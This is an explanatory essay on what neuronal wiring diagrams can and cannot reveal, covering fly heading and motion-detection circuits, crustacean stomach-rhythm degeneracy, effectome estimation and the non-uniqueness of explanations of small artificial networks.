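The fly's sense of direction is one of the clearest cases in which wiring has helped explain a computation. A group of cells in the centre of the brain, called EPG neurons, tracks which way the fly is facing. Their activity forms a bump on a ring, and the bump moves around the ring as the fly turns. Neurons that signal a turn connect to the ring with a slight offset, which suggests that they push the bump to one side when they become active.

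The ring also needs visual landmarks to keep the bump accurate. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* (Garner, Kind and colleagues, 2024) traces the pathway that supplies them. MeTu neurons carry signals out of the visual system to TuBu neurons, which connect to ER neurons, which connect to the ring. In one channel of this pathway, each TuBu neuron receives input from MeTu neurons at the same horizontal position in the visual field, whatever their vertical position. A cell with such inputs should respond to a vertical stripe at one horizontal position, and its response to a small object should not depend on how high the object appears. Physiologists already knew that vertical stripes strongly influence the heading cells.

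Garner and colleagues identified ten subtypes of MeTu neuron and inferred what visual information each probably carries. Some subtypes receive input from the upper rim of the eye, where cells detect the polarisation of skylight, which many insects use to navigate. Others receive input from cells sensitive to ultraviolet light. They then confirmed some of these predictions with recordings.

### Predicting what unrecorded cells do

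Physiologists had discovered what the cells in the heading circuit do before anyone had the full wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, observes that this order was typical, and that researchers used wiring to explain motion detection, heading and reward signals only after recordings had revealed them. He attempted a harder test, predicting the function of cells from which nobody had reported a recording.

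Seung chose the Dm3 cells of the fly's visual system, which come in three types, each with branches that point in a different direction. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells. The fly's eye is a grid of hexagonal facets, with one Tm1 cell for each point on the grid. For every Dm3 cell, Seung counted the synapses it receives from each Tm1 cell and plotted the counts on the grid. The resulting map estimates the cell's receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus makes it respond.

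The receptive fields were typically about four times as long as wide, and those of each type lined up with one of the three main axes of the grid. Seung predicted that each type responds best to edges or bars at its own orientation. He found another three types, called TmY, with elongated inputs roughly perpendicular to those of the Dm3 types. Each Dm3 type mostly connects to the other two Dm3 types and to the TmY type perpendicular to it. Since Dm3 cells are probably inhibitory, this arrangement would suppress responses to the wrong orientation. Theorists proposed the same arrangement for the mammalian visual cortex more than 50 years ago.

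Besides the wiring, the prediction relied on earlier recordings showing that each Tm1 cell responds to a spot about one facet wide, and on evidence about the cells' chemicals, which Seung used to decide which connections were inhibitory. He also assumed that a Dm3 cell adds up its direct inputs and that indirect paths only modify the response. If recordings show receptive fields longer than he predicted, this assumption was wrong.

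The missing information matters more further along the pathway. The cell type LC10e receives input from two TmY types with different orientations. Suppose each input contributes 1 when active. With a threshold of 0.5, either input activates the cell, so it detects an edge at either orientation. With a threshold of 1.5, it needs both inputs and may detect a corner. The connectome is the same in both cases. Seung suggested that LC10e detects corners but called this speculation. Another type, LC15, receives input from all three TmY types. Earlier recordings had shown that it responds to bars at any orientation, which fits a low threshold.

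Seung compares his maps of Tm1 inputs to the kernels of a convolutional network, the small sets of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had read curve detectors from weights of this kind. They also had the exact sign and strength of each weight and the bias of each unit, which plays the role of the threshold that Seung could not determine. These values are enough to calculate whether a unit needs one input or both.

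### Measuring an effectome

Another way to supply the missing strengths is to measure them throughout the brain. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose this for the fly. An effectome is a table of how strongly each neuron directly affects every other. In the simplest version, the activity of all the neurons at one moment, written r, determines their activity a moment later:

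rₜ₊₁ = W rₜ

The entries of W are the effects to be measured. Recordings alone can give the wrong entries, because if a hidden third neuron drives both X and Y, their activity will rise and fall together even when X has no effect on Y.

Pospisil and colleagues avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, a technique from statistics. A laser, switched on and off at random, stimulates X and affects Y only through X. Because the laser is independent of the hidden neuron, any relationship between the laser and Y must come from X. The effect of X on Y is then

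effect = covariance(laser, Y) / covariance(laser, X)

If the laser raises X's activity by 4 units on average and Y's by 1, the effect of X on Y is 0.25, no matter how strongly the hidden neuron drives both.

The fly's brain has roughly 100,000 neurons, so there are about 10 billion possible effects of one neuron on another, and the noise in so many estimates would hide the real effects. But only about 0.01% of pairs have a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues therefore use the connectome as a prior, an expectation set before seeing the data. For each pair, the expected effect is proportional to the number of synapses, with a positive or negative sign. The allowed variation around it equals its size plus a small constant.

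A made-up example shows how this saves data. Suppose the laser experiment gives an estimate of 0.5 for each of two pairs, with a noise variance of 0.99, and the small constant is 0.01. The first pair has no synapses, so its expected effect is 0 with a variance of 0.01, and the combined estimate falls to 0.005. The second pair has an expected effect of 0.4 with a variance of 0.41, and its combined estimate is about 0.43. The prior removes most of the false effects and keeps the plausible ones. More data can override the prior. If they reduce the noise variance to 0.001, the estimate for the unconnected pair rises to about 0.45.

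In simulations, the prior reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. However, Pospisil and colleagues generated the simulated brain's effects from the connectome, with some random changes, so the prior was bound to be fairly accurate. If synapse counts predict influence as poorly in the fly as they did in the worm atlas, the method would still reach the right answer eventually, but the prior would reduce the amount of data needed by much less.

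The wiring could also reduce the experimental work by showing where to start. Pospisil and colleagues set W equal to the signed synapse counts and calculated its eigenvectors, patterns of activity that keep their shape from one moment to the next as they grow, shrink or change sign (some also rotate between two patterns). Those with the largest eigenvalues last longest. In the top ten, about 50 neurons on average accounted for three-quarters of each pattern, few enough to stimulate and record. The first picked out a small group of cells that compare motion across the two eyes, a circuit other researchers had recently proposed. Another contained ring neurons that all inhibit one another. In a simulation, the neuron with the strongest input silenced the rest, which would let the heading circuit select one part of the visual scene. Nobody had measured the effects between these neurons, so the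 circuits were hypotheses.

### Where wiring has been informative

The successes in the fly come from circuits with many copies of the same cell type. Seung averaged over 1,273 Dm3 cells, whose inputs come from a grid with known positions in the visual field, so the errors in individual cells largely cancelled out. The worm's wiring, like the fly's, is similar from one animal to the next, but most of the worm's cell types consist of just two neurons, one on each side, so there is far less repetition within a single animal.

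Researchers also had an idea of the function before they interpreted the wiring. They knew that the EPG neurons track heading, and Seung had the theory of orientation detectors in the visual cortex to guide him. Researchers had no such guide for the worm's neuron AVJ. Earlier work had linked it to egg-laying and forward movement. Its wiring and the responses that Randi and colleagues measured both suggest that it also helps coordinate backward movement, but neither shows what it computes. Inês de Haan Vicente, who helped map the male fly's taste circuits, described their wiring diagram in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* as a "hypothesis-generation tool". An experimenter can use it to find which neurons lie between taste and walking, and therefore which ones to manipulate.

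## One rhythm from many parameter settings: the crustacean stomach circuit

Studies of a small circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters show that healthy animals produce the same rhythm with very different values for the connection strengths and cell properties that a connectome omits. This suggests that physiologists often can't measure these values in a few animals and apply the results to the whole species.

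### The stomatogastric ganglion

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of 25 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, that controls stomach muscles. Physiologists can recognise the same neurons in every animal by the nerves that connect them to particular muscles, and they worked out the connections between the neurons decades ago by recording from the cells. As *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* explains, the ganglion produces a gastric mill rhythm for chewing and a pyloric rhythm for pumping and filtering the chewed food. It keeps producing both in a dish of salt solution, much as it does in the animal, so experimenters can study natural activity with direct access to the cells.

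The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second in crabs and has three phases, each a burst of spikes from a different group of neurons. The pacemakers, one AB neuron and two PD neurons, burst first. The single LP neuron follows, and then the PY neurons.

All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so no neuron excites the next one in the sequence. The pacemakers burst on their own and silence LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP and PY rebound, firing because the inhibition has stopped. LP rebounds sooner because the pacemakers inhibit it mainly through a fast synapse, while PY receives more of its inhibition through a slow synapse whose effect takes longer to fade.

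### Twenty million model circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied how much the cells and synapses could vary without disrupting this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for all the PY cells. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the conductances of their ion channels. A conductance measures how easily current flows through a channel or synapse.

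The model has seven synapses. Four have five possible strengths each and three have six, ranging from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (nS). A synapse of 0 nS has no effect, while one of 100 nS practically fixes the receiving cell's voltage for as long as the input lasts. The model allows 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells and 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses, or 20,250,000 circuits in total. Prinz and colleagues took several months to simulate them all, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

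| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order, with a gap after the pacemaker's burst | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the lobsters' range on 15 features, such as the period and the length of each burst | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that met the stricter requirement included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nS. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of these circuits. Physiologists had already found this synapse to be weak in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also presented two circuits with almost identical rhythms, though every conductance they plotted differed between them by at least a factor of three.

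The lobsters' range was fairly wide, so the circuits that fell within it might have resembled each other only roughly. To check this, Prinz and colleagues chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, searched for others within 10% of each on all 15 features, and found 534, 633 and 207 matches. Within each group, most synapse strengths still covered the full range, although the three groups used different pacemakers.

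Degeneracy means that different parameters or structures can produce the same function. Not all parameters will do, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter requirement. The rhythm depends on how the parameter values combine. Some circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms because their cells differed. In others, the pacemaker inhibited LP mainly through the slow synapse and PY mainly through the fast one, so PY fired before LP.

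Prinz and colleagues called their models semi-realistic and warned that circuits which also had to work under different chemical conditions might vary less. Later models with different equations still show wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range across circuits that all had the same order of events. But some parameters matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 degenerate versions of the pyloric circuit and found that they tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the cells' own channels.

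### Variation between real animals

Real animals vary too. In *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) compared the LP neurons of different crabs and found two- to fourfold differences in three potassium currents. The amounts of messenger RNA, from which a cell makes its channels, varied by similar factors. But the two PD neurons of any one crab had similar amounts of messenger RNA for two of the channel genes, so measurement error probably doesn't explain most of the variation.

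Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, related this kind of variation to the rhythm. They recorded 69 crabs, whose pyloric periods ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds. The timing of each burst as a fraction of the cycle was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. In smaller groups of these crabs, the strengths of two synapses onto LP varied several-fold, and a current that neuromodulators activate varied almost sixfold.

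Some of these differences seem to offset each other. Crabs with a stronger synapse from AB to LP tended to have weaker synapses from PD to LP, with a correlation of −0.46. The standard deviation was 32.5% of the mean for the AB synapse and 40.5% for the PD synapses, but only 18.9% for their combined strength. Crabs with strong PD synapses, which delay LP's firing, also tended to have a larger current that makes LP easier to excite.

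These correlations are evidence of compensation but don't prove that the rhythm requires it. Goaillard and colleagues point out that some correlations could be by-products of how cells develop. A parameter can also vary because it has little effect. For example, once an inhibitory synapse is strong enough to silence its target, making it stronger may change nothing.

### When averages fail

Modellers often build one "typical" cell by averaging measurements from several animals. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed how this can go wrong. They gave 2,000 model neurons random conductances and selected the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A neuron built with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

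Two of the 164 neurons show why. Their sodium and potassium conductances, in millisiemens per square centimetre, were:

| | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 225 | 60 | more than 1 expected |

A second spike needs enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to reset the cell after the first spike. Neuron A has too little potassium conductance and neuron B too little sodium conductance, so each fires only once. Their average has enough of both. Another neuron simulated by Golowasch and colleagues had almost the same values as this average, 229 and 60.2, and fired more than one spike per burst, although its other conductances also differed from those of A and B. They did not simulate the exact average.

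On a plot of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis, so their average falls in the space between the arms. The standard deviation doesn't show that this average is unrepresentative. When Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 new neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations, only 28% fired one spike per burst.

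Averaging did work for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. To tell whether it works in a given case, an experimenter has to measure several conductances in the same cell. If one laboratory measures the sodium conductance in some cells and another measures the potassium conductance in others, both will find that low values are common, but neither will discover that a one-spike neuron needs only one of the two to be low.

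### Neuromodulation

A single animal's parameters also change over time. Neuromodulators are chemical signals that change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. They come from neurons inside and outside the circuit, and some arrive through the blood. When one binds to a cell's receptors, it starts chemical reactions that alter the cell's channels or synapses over seconds, minutes or hours. A neuron that fired steadily may begin to burst, and a synapse that had no effect may start to influence its target. Bargmann and Marder (2013) write in *From the connectome to brain function* that every neuron and synapse in the stomatogastric ganglion is subject to such changes.

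The pyloric rhythm runs continuously, while the gastric mill rhythm comes and goes and depends on signals from neurons outside the ganglion. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* gives periods of about 1 second for the pyloric rhythm and 6 to 10 seconds for the gastric mill rhythm. Some neurons take part in both rhythms.

The LPG neuron normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, because electrical synapses couple it to the pacemakers. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* reports that it can also fire with the gastric mill rhythm. Experimenters applied a peptide that an outside neuron, MCN5, releases into the ganglion, and they silenced LP, as MCN5 itself does. LPG then alternated between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and longer bursts in time with the gastric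 mill rhythm. A diagram that assigns LPG to the pyloric circuit is therefore incomplete when the peptide is present and LP is silent.

Even when a neuron visibly switches rhythms, the cause may be unclear. Bargmann and Marder describe a simulation in which two neurons produce a fast rhythm, two produce a slow one, and a fifth is connected to both pairs. The fifth neuron switched rhythms whether the modellers weakened the chemical synapses onto it, the electrical synapses, or the inhibition within each pair.

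*Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that several neuromodulators applied together at moderate concentrations made the pyloric rhythms of different animals more alike.

### Similar rhythms under stress

Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may react differently when conditions change. Suppose a neuron in one animal receives 5 units of excitation and 3 of inhibition, while the same neuron in another animal receives 10 and 8. The net input is 2 in both. If heat halves the inhibition, the net input rises to 3.5 in the first animal and 6 in the second.

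Crabs' pyloric rhythms keep the same order of bursts over a wide range of temperatures, but in extreme heat they break down at different temperatures and in different ways from crab to crab. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* tested how pH affects the circuits for the stomach and the heart. Both circuits tolerated large changes, but the limits varied between animals and between the two circuits.

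A circuit has many more parameters than its rhythm has measurable features, so the rhythm alone can't determine the parameters. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls differences in parameters that don't show in the rhythm "cryptic" and suggests using perturbations to find them. For example, an experimenter can inject current into one neuron and use the shift in the other neurons' timing to estimate how they are connected. Many such tests should rule out more possible circuits than a long recording of the undisturbed rhythm would.

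### What holds for one animal and what holds for all

Some claims about the pyloric circuit hold for the whole species. For example, the pacemakers drive the rhythm, the followers fire on rebound, and a weak synapse from LP to PY seems to be a general requirement. A claim about the strength of a particular channel may hold only for the animal in which it was measured. A claim about the effect of blocking that channel with a drug may also hold only for that animal, since another animal may have more of a different channel that can compensate. Claims about relationships, such as the trade-off between the AB and PD synapses, fall between these two kinds because they describe a population even though the individual values differ.

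Bargmann and Marder use this circuit and the worm to argue that wiring "alone does not sufficiently constrain a system." Their main example from the worm is its escape from a touch on the tail. The PLM sensory neurons make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neurons, but only one of these classes, PVC, is essential for the escape. PLM connects to PVC through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses, so looking for the most synapses would not have identified this route. Bargmann and Marder conclude that researchers also need to record activity, manipulate it and build models.

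They still consider the diagrams useful. Researchers used the worm's map to choose which cells to destroy in the touch experiments. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Bargmann said that her group looks at the wiring diagrams every time it does an experiment. The article reports that many in the field use the slogan "A connectome is necessary, but not sufficient."

### Many explanations of one artificial network

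Artificial networks are degenerate, meaning that different weights can produce the same function. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two ReLU units, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. For an input of 3 the units output 3 and 0, and for −3 they output 0 and 3. Swapping the two weights doesn't change the function, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives each unit a weight of 0, so the output is always 0. In separately trained networks, different units may do the same job. The networks may also have learned different solutions, although networks with different weights can still share the same dynamics.

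A researcher can still explain one particular network. Its weights are fixed and readable, and a correct account of how they produce its outputs remains correct even if another network does the same job differently. The same is true of each of Prinz and colleagues' simulated circuits. But degeneracy limits which other networks the explanation applies to.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that a single network can still have several competing explanations. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameters. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard. They trained networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

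In their main example, a network with only two hidden layers of three units each computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of logic gates give this result. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the units in each circuit as logic gates, consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

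They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching the network for units that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs, a procedure closely related to activation patching. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 possible placements in the network.

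In further tests, the median number of explanations, or labelled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

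Some of this ambiguity comes from the tests. If a network has two redundant paths, either may reproduce the output alone, and a full explanation would include both. Removing everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit can produce the output, but not how much the intact network relies on it. XOR also has only four basic input combinations, so many descriptions will fit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from such tiny networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

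They also reply pragmatically that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is enough for some purposes, such as choosing which unit to edit. It is less satisfactory if two explanations agree on every test so far but predict different behaviour in a new situation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards for those who want a single explanation, which would have to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

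## How the fly's motion detector was worked out

Many circuits can produce the same behaviour, so one kind of evidence rarely settles how a circuit works. Researchers used several kinds to work out how a fruit fly detects the direction of motion, and each ruled out some alternatives that the others left open. They began in the 1950s with an algorithm, nearly sixty years before anyone identified the neurons that carry it out.

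A photoreceptor, the cell that turns light into an electrical signal, responds the same way whether a bar crosses its field of view from the left or the right. The bar's direction affects only the order in which neighbouring photoreceptors respond, so some cell further along the circuit must compare their signals over time.

### The beetle and the correlator

Bernhard Hassenstein, a biologist, and Werner Reichardt, a physicist, studied motion vision in the beetle *Chlorophanus*. Like many animals, the beetle turns to follow its surroundings when they move. Reichardt (1961) notes in *Autocorrelation, a principle for evaluation of sensory information* that such "optomotor responses" vary continuously in strength, so an experimenter can measure how they depend on the stimulus.

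*Werner Reichardt* (Poggio and Geiger, 2011) describes how Hassenstein and Reichardt glued the beetle to a rod by its back, so that it could not move its head or eyes relative to the surroundings. The beetle gripped a globe made of forking ribs, which rotated under its feet as it walked. At every fork it had to go left or right, and the proportion of left and right choices showed how strongly it was trying to turn.

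The results implied that the beetle compares signals from at least two sensors that receive light from slightly different places. In 1956 Hassenstein and Reichardt published a model of the comparison, now known as the Hassenstein–Reichardt correlator. It has two neighbouring inputs, A and B. One half of the model delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the signal from B. If something moves from A to B at a suitable speed, the delayed signal arrives at the same time as the signal from B, and the product is large. The other half delays the signal from B instead and multiplies it by the signal from A. The model subtracts the second product from the first and averages the result over time, so motion from A to B gives a positive output and motion from B to A a negative one.

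The multiplication is essential because, if the model added the two signals, its average output would be the sum of their averages, which is the same whichever input responds first.

### What the correlator predicts

The model is precise enough to calculate its response to a drifting grating, a pattern of stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Let Δ be the angle between the two inputs, λ the spatial period (the angle from one bright stripe to the next), ω the angular frequency (2π times the number of stripes that pass each second) and τ the delay. Input B receives the same wave as A, but later in the cycle by φ = 2πΔ/λ. If brightness varies around its mean with an amplitude of 1, the signals are

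A = cos(ωt) and B = cos(ωt − φ)

When two waves have the same frequency, their product averages half the cosine of the phase difference between them. Delaying A shifts its phase by ωτ, so the first half of the model averages ½cos(φ − ωτ). Delaying B gives ½cos(φ + ωτ). The difference is

R = ½cos(φ − ωτ) − ½cos(φ + ωτ) = sin(2πΔ/λ) · sin(ωτ)

Suppose the inputs are 5° apart, the stripes repeat every 30°, four stripes pass each second, and the delay is 25 milliseconds. The first factor is sin(60°), or 0.87, and the second is sin(36°), or 0.59, so R is about 0.51. Reversing the motion changes the sign of φ, so R becomes −0.51.

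With finer stripes, the model gets the direction wrong. If λ is 8°, the first factor is sin(225°) and R is about −0.42, although the grating still moves from A to B. When a pattern repeats every 8°, a shift of 5° to the right looks the same as a shift of 3° to the left. An animal with this detector should therefore turn the wrong way whenever λ is between one and two times the spacing of the inputs.

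The model also predicts that the width of the stripes doesn't change the frequency that gives the largest response, because only the first factor contains λ and only the second contains ω. With a delay of 25 milliseconds, sin(ωτ) peaks at 10 stripes per second. The response is therefore largest at 300° per second for stripes that repeat every 30°, and at 600° per second for stripes twice as wide, so a correlator doesn't measure speed. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, present the model with a low-pass filter, which smooths a signal and thereby delays it, instead of a pure delay. The second factor then becomes ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²), where τ is the filter's time constant. With τ at 25 milliseconds, the peak moves to about 6.4 stripes per second, but it still doesn't depend on λ.

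The multiplication also predicts an illusion. Suppose a bright spot at A produces a signal of +1, and a dark spot then appears at B and produces −1 just as the delayed signal arrives. The product is −1, which in the model signals motion from B to A. A pattern that swaps light and dark at every step should therefore appear to move backwards. People do see this illusion, which is called reverse-phi. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) cites experiments that found it in flies' behaviour and in their motion-detecting cells. Dhawan also produced it in trained networks without the fly's wiring, so a reversal alone can't identify the mechanism.

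Poggio and Geiger write that experimenters confirmed the model's counterintuitive predictions one by one. These results established what the insect computes at the level of the whole animal, but they could not show which cells do the computation.

### A rival scheme and a missing cell

In 1965, Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different scheme to explain recordings from the rabbit's retina. It also has two inputs and a delay, but the delayed signal blocks the response. When motion is in the wrong direction, called the null direction, the blocking signal is already present when the other input becomes active, whereas in the preferred direction it arrives too late to block the response. Barlow and Levick described the operation as "and not", and Borst and colleagues treat it as a division.

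An experimenter can distinguish this veto from one half of the Hassenstein–Reichardt model by flashing two neighbouring spots in sequence and comparing the response to the second flash with the response to that flash alone.

| Order of the flashes | Hassenstein–Reichardt | Barlow–Levick |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred direction | Larger than alone | No change |
| Null direction | No change | Smaller than alone |

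This test only works on the cell that makes the comparison, and for decades nobody could record from that cell in a fly. In the 1970s, physiologists found large neurons deep in the fly's visual system, called lobula plate tangential cells. Their voltage rises during motion in one direction and falls during motion in the other, as the model's subtraction requires, and their responses to the frequency and contrast of gratings also matched the model. But each tangential cell combines signals from a large part of the visual field, so the comparison between neighbouring points had to happen earlier in the pathway. The medulla, one of these earlier stages, consists of repeated columns, one for each point in the visual field, each containing more than 60 cell types. Anatomists had drawn these cells, but most were too small to record from with electrodes, so researchers could only guess what they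 did.

### T4 and T5

Genetic methods gave researchers access to these cells in the fruit fly. Geneticists cross two lines of flies, one that carries an added gene and one that determines which cell type will use it. Depending on the gene, the chosen cells may glow when they are active, because calcium enters them, or stop sending signals to other cells.

The first result from these methods was that the fly computes motion separately in two pathways, an ON pathway for things that get brighter and an OFF pathway for things that get darker. The 1956 model had no such division. When Joesch and colleagues blocked a cell type called L1, the tangential cells responded less to increases in brightness. Blocking another type, L2, reduced their responses to decreases in brightness.

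Anatomy suggested that L1 leads to a cell type called T4 and L2 to one called T5. Each type has four subtypes, and each subtype sends its output to a different layer of the lobula plate. In 2013, Maisak and colleagues imaged calcium in these cells while gratings moved in four directions, and found that each layer responded to a different direction. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones.

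Silencing T4 and T5 showed that the tangential cells and some of the fly's behaviour depend on their signals. Blocking T4 eliminated the tangential cells' responses and the fly's turning responses to moving bright edges, while blocking T5 eliminated both for dark edges. With both blocked, the tangential cells no longer responded to motion, and flies also failed to land on or avoid approaching objects. These lesions are much easier to interpret than the ones on the microprocessor, where each game mixed many operations. Moving bright and dark edges differ only in contrast, so the results separate the two pathways. Later recordings showed that none of the cells that supply T4 and T5 prefers a direction, apart from neighbouring cells of the same subtype, so the comparison must take place in T4 and T5 themselves.

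The subtraction turned out to happen at the tangential cells. T4 and T5 excite the tangential cells in their own layer and also excite LPi cells, which inhibit the tangential cells in the adjacent layer, which represents the opposite direction. When Mauss and colleagues silenced LPi cells, the tangential cells still responded to the preferred direction, but their voltage no longer dropped in response to the null direction. They also began to respond to patterns that contain opposite motions, such as the expanding view during forward flight. Borst and colleagues conclude that T4 and T5 are selective enough without the subtraction, and that it helps tangential cells distinguish one kind of self-motion from another. Theorists had previously thought that it corrected for poorly selective detectors.

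Separate pathways also made reverse-phi harder to explain. The illusion requires bright and dark signals to interact, which seems impossible if the pathways never mix. Simulations showed that cells in one pathway can produce the reversal if part of their response to a change in brightness persists. But Salazar-Gatzimas and colleagues found that T4 and T5 respond to certain pairs of bright and dark flashes in the null direction, which implies that bright and dark signals interact in those cells. The original model had correctly predicted the illusion but did not show how it arises.

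### Both rivals in one cell

Once T4 had been identified, researchers could carry out the test with flashes. In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (2016), Haag and colleagues used a telescope to direct light at individual columns of the eye while they imaged T4 cells. They presented three 472-millisecond pulses along a vertical line. The cell responded more strongly than the sum of its responses to each pulse alone when the pulses moved upwards, and more weakly than that sum when they moved downwards. The enhancement predicted by Hassenstein and Reichardt occurred on one side of the cell's receptive field, and the suppression predicted by Barlow and Levick on the other. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (2017), a follow-up, found the same arrangement in all four subtypes of both T4 and T5.

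Haag and colleagues proposed a detector with three inputs, in which a slow signal from one side multiplies a fast central signal and a slow signal from the other side divides it. Suppose, for illustration, that each slow signal is 1 at rest and 2 when active, and that the central signal is 1. In the preferred direction, the multiplying signal is active first, and the output is 2 × 1/1 = 2. In the null direction, the dividing signal is active first, and the output is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. The preferred response is therefore four times as large as the null response, whereas either mechanism alone would make it only twice as large.

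Wiring diagrams from electron microscopy closely matched this scheme. They showed which cells contact T4 and where on its dendrite, the branched part of the cell that receives inputs.

| Part of the T4 dendrite | Main inputs | Chemical released | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side that preferred motion reaches first | Mi9 | Glutamate | Slow |
| Centre | Mi1, Tm3 | Acetylcholine | Fast |
| Side that preferred motion reaches last | Mi4, C3, CT1 | GABA | Mi4 is slow, CT1 faster |

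Acetylcholine excites T4 and GABA inhibits it. The diagram supplied the positions, but the timing came from recordings of the input cells.

### Does the cell multiply?

Calcium is an indirect measure of a cell's voltage, so a cell that only adds its inputs could appear to multiply them. If calcium rose with the square of the voltage, two overlapping inputs of 1 would produce a signal of 4, while the responses to each input alone would add up to only 2.

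In *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* (2019), Gruntman, Romani and Reiser measured voltage in T5 cells with electrodes, as they had in T4 cells in 2018. They found suppression in the null direction but no enhancement in the preferred direction. In T4, adding up the responses to single flashes in the right order reproduced about half of the cell's selectivity, and a model with ordinary excitation and inhibition accounted for the rest.

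This is consistent with the argument that a sum cannot reveal direction, because that argument applies to averages, while a sum's peak can depend on the order of its parts. Suppose excitation briefly adds 1 and a longer-lasting inhibition subtracts 0.5. The peak is 1 if excitation comes first and 0.5 if inhibition does, although the average is the same. Wienecke and colleagues compared voltage and calcium indicators and saw neither enhancement nor suppression in the voltage, so they attributed both to the step from voltage to calcium.

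Borst had meanwhile suggested how a cell could multiply without special machinery. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (2018) bases the proposal on Mi9, a neuron that is active in the dark and falls silent when light reaches it. Mi9 releases glutamate, which opens chloride channels in T4, and these act like a leak that weakens any excitation. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction silences Mi9 first, so the channels close and the excitation that follows has a larger effect.

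At first the evidence looked unfavourable. By 2019, experimenters had failed to detect a drop in glutamate when a bright bar appeared. Silencing Mi9 and reducing the receptor for its glutamate in T4 and T5 also slightly increased the flies' turning, although losing the enhancement might be expected to reduce it.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested the proposal by recording the voltage of T4 and five of its input types in living flies. Puffs of glutamate reduced T4's input resistance (how much a given current changes its voltage) by about a quarter. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the cell responded. It didn't rise for the null direction or for dark edges. Removing the glutamate receptor from T4 eliminated the rise.

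Their model calculates T4's voltage as an average of the voltages towards which its different channels pull it, weighted by how open the channels are:

V = (−71g₁ − 21g₂ − 65g₃) / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

Here g₁ is the conductance opened by Mi9's glutamate, g₂ is the conductance opened by excitation, and g₃ is a constant leak. Voltages are in millivolts. This version omits the inhibition from Mi4 and C3. We set the leak to 0.5, as Groschner and colleagues did, and suppose that Mi9 contributes 1 in the dark and excitation contributes 0.5 when present.

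| Condition | g₁ | g₂ | Voltage | Change from rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest in the dark | 1 | 0 | −69 | |
| Excitation only | 1 | 0.5 | −57 | +12 |
| Mi9 silenced only | 0 | 0 | −65 | +4 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | −43 | +26 |

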